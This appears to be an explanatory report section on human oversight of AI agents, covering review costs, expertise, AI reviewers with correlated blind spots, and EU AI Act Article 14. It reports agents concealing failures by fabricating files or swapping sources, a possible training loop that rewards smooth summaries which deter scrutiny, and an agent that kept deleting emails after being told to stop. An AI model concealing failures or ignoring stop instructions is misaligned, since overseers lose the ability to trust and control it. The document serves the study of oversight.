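A browser draws its padlock outside the area that a website controls. A chatbot may produce its citations and confidence rating with the same model that wrote the answer, as if a website drew its own padlock. The citations and rating can then be wrong for the same reason as the answer. A model that has confused two drugs may cite a page about the wrong one and give its answer a 95% confidence rating.

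The comparison with phishing makes chatbots look a little worse than they are. A phisher puts a fake padlock on a page to deceive people, and that padlock carries no information. A chatbot's ratings may still be right on average, and a reader can open the links.

Some agents do mislead the people overseeing them, though. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating a file or quietly replacing a source they couldn't reach. It also describes how training could make this worse. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly and developers treat those approvals as success, the next model learns to write smooth summaries that discourage questions. The paper presents this loop as a risk and doesn't claim that anyone has observed it from start to finish.

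Checks by other software can also rely on unverified claims. Yan's model sorted each tool by the name and description its developer wrote. No central authority verifies these, so a developer could label a malicious tool as a calendar viewer. Hossain's system keeps its own record of what the agent did and ties the user's approval to the exact action shown on the screen, so the agent can't swap an attachment after the user has clicked.

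### Is there a safe default?

An agent can usually wait, so the safe default is for software to hold a risky action until somebody approves it. That software has to be separate from the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. Stopping can also do harm, because an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than before.

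Chrome's blue button makes it easy to turn back from a suspicious website, but a chatbot's answer has no equivalent. The reader has already read the answer, and the careless response is to believe it. A developer could withhold low-rated answers or claims that software can't match to a source, but this would also withhold some correct answers. Someone who turns back from a suspicious website often loses only a little time, while someone who rejects a chatbot's answer is still left with the work they wanted it to do.

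### Common errors make checking worth more

Many people will never encounter a network attack, but AI errors can be common. By Herley's cost rule, checking for AI errors can therefore be worth more of a person's time. The table values time at $30 an hour. Its inputs are invented except for the 13.6% used in the last row, which is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused.

| What the person checks | Chance of a problem | Loss | Chance of catching it | Time worth spending |
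|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web address | 1 in 10,000 | $500 | 90% | 5 seconds |
| A chatbot's answer | 1 in 20 | $20 | 50% | 1 minute |
| An agent's action | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | 13.6% | 16 seconds |

The value in the last row is low because people have little reason to look for problems they seldom catch. If a better prompt raised detection to 50%, that check would also be worth a minute.

Common errors should also make it easier to stay alert, since people miss a smaller share of targets that appear often. But people can still miss common errors. In the experiment on medical questions, half the AI's answers were wrong, yet people accepted about half of the wrong ones, probably because many didn't know enough to recognise a mistake.

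The advantage also shrinks as AI systems improve. If an agent oversteps only once in 10,000 actions, its user is, like the bank customer, watching for something that almost never happens.

### Does expertise help?

Organisations can train and pay the people who oversee AI, which browser makers could not do with the public. The results so far are mixed. Advanced programmers fixed more silent defects than beginners, though both groups were small. Technical experts were no better than other people at noticing compromised agents, and radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare.

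*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 13 of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. Even in this group, developers took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, an assumption that can lead them to miss defects the tests don't catch. Interviews can't show how often such shortcuts fail, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

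*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects evidence from public services. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing a defendant, typically with worse results. Child-welfare staff using a screening tool in Allegheny County did better, overriding many of its errors.

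Expertise is also narrower than a job title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that experts rely on AI too much when a task lies slightly outside their field, as when a seasoned developer has an agent write in an unfamiliar programming language. They propose changing the overseer's job as well as the training, so that reviewers don't benefit when the work passes and don't have output targets that punish careful reading. A developer who approves their own agent's actions under a deadline meets neither condition.

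### Should another AI do the reviewing?

The best evidence for automated reviewers is that Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than its human testers did, and didn't tire. Even Mitchell and colleagues, who object to how companies are sidelining people, recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't need human judgment. The dispute is about what happens when software also does most of the checks that do need it.

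The reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. Two reviewers that each miss 11% of dangerous actions would together miss 1.2% if their mistakes were independent, but 5.5% if the second missed half of what the first missed.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Changing the type of reviewer may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge, although some of those "errors" may reflect disagreement among the human raters. Mixed panels worked better in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). Of the combinations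 tested, majority votes were most accurate when leading models were combined with open-weight ones, which anybody can download.

These studies mostly tested models on answering questions or grading answers. They show that shared blind spots are a real risk, but they don't measure how often an agent and its reviewer would both overlook a destructive command. A person isn't a fully independent check either, since Anthropic's testers caught few of the commands that its classifier missed.

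Some blind spots are easy to fix by showing the reviewer source material. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI judge missed a faulty answer but flagged it when the researchers also showed it three passages of source material. Reviewers need the evidence, but they may be better off without the agent's arguments, which Anthropic withholds from its classifier.

The reviewer also needs to be checked. AI companies already use AI systems for part of their internal safety testing and oversight, but there is no settled way to verify that a reviewing model is trustworthy. Key transparency has outside auditors for this purpose, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* reports that the automatic reviewers in commercial agents often show users little about how they decide.

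Mitchell and colleagues worry more about the effect on the people doing the oversight. They draw on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. Decades of research on automation make this plausible for AI agents too, but the direct evidence is thinner. It includes developers' own accounts of losing focus and early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI help.

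However, the argument doesn't favour approving every action by hand. Repeatedly clicking "Allow" doesn't give people practice at programming, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves say that overseeing agents wears down the overseer. They suggest that people regularly do the work without AI, rotate between tasks and be tested with planted errors to check that they are paying attention. An organisation could do all of this while software reviewed routine actions.

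They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, but an agent acts, and the user must follow its plan while the agent carries it out. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting will be harder.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. An agent that tidies somebody's files would probably fall outside this category. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

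- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate.

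Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment postponing these duties came into force on 27 July 2026. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for technical standards that companies could follow. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

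Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves room for the lesson about interrupting rarely, because an overseer must be able to intervene effectively but needn't take part in each decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts it with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and so seems to call for a person in every decision. The kind of oversight Article 14 describes could protect people better than a clerk who approves everything.

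The clause on automation bias looks weaker, because people can know about a bias and still have it. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. A provider might also try to meet the duty with an on-screen notice, which would be another passive indicator.

### Green's criticism and the replies

Green surveyed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Green also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty software look safe to adopt, and by shifting the blame for its errors from the officials who chose it to the frontline staff who use it.

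One of Green's examples is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, provided that it came with a written warning listing concerns about the tool. Judges still had to decide for themselves how much to discount the score, which the same court had praised as useful.

This complicates the claim that keeping people involved preserves accountability. Someone can still be blamed, but that person may have had to decide in 16 seconds from a file name. Green would instead require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that people can oversee it, and then submit the justification for public approval.

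Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, because human operators do sometimes catch automated errors, and that it is useful to ask when they do. They argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and attention, and the intention to do the job properly. A developer looking at the command "python3 setup.py" can refuse it but doesn't know enough to judge it. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars all day without incident may have the necessary power and knowledge and still lose concentration.

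Green's evidence also applies only partly to agents. Much of it concerns people second-guessing predictions that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A person reviewing an agent's command can sometimes see what it will do, such as delete six signed contracts, and can base the decision on that.

The four conditions help explain why oversight fails, but they can't establish that a particular arrangement works. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares checklists with experiments as ways to test this. An auditor can easily use a checklist to confirm that a system has a stop button. An experiment can measure whether overseers press it when they should, but running one takes expertise in studying users. Only the experiment would produce the evidence that Green wants. Article 14 doesn't say what share of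 errors an overseer must catch, and the standards that might specify this are still unfinished.
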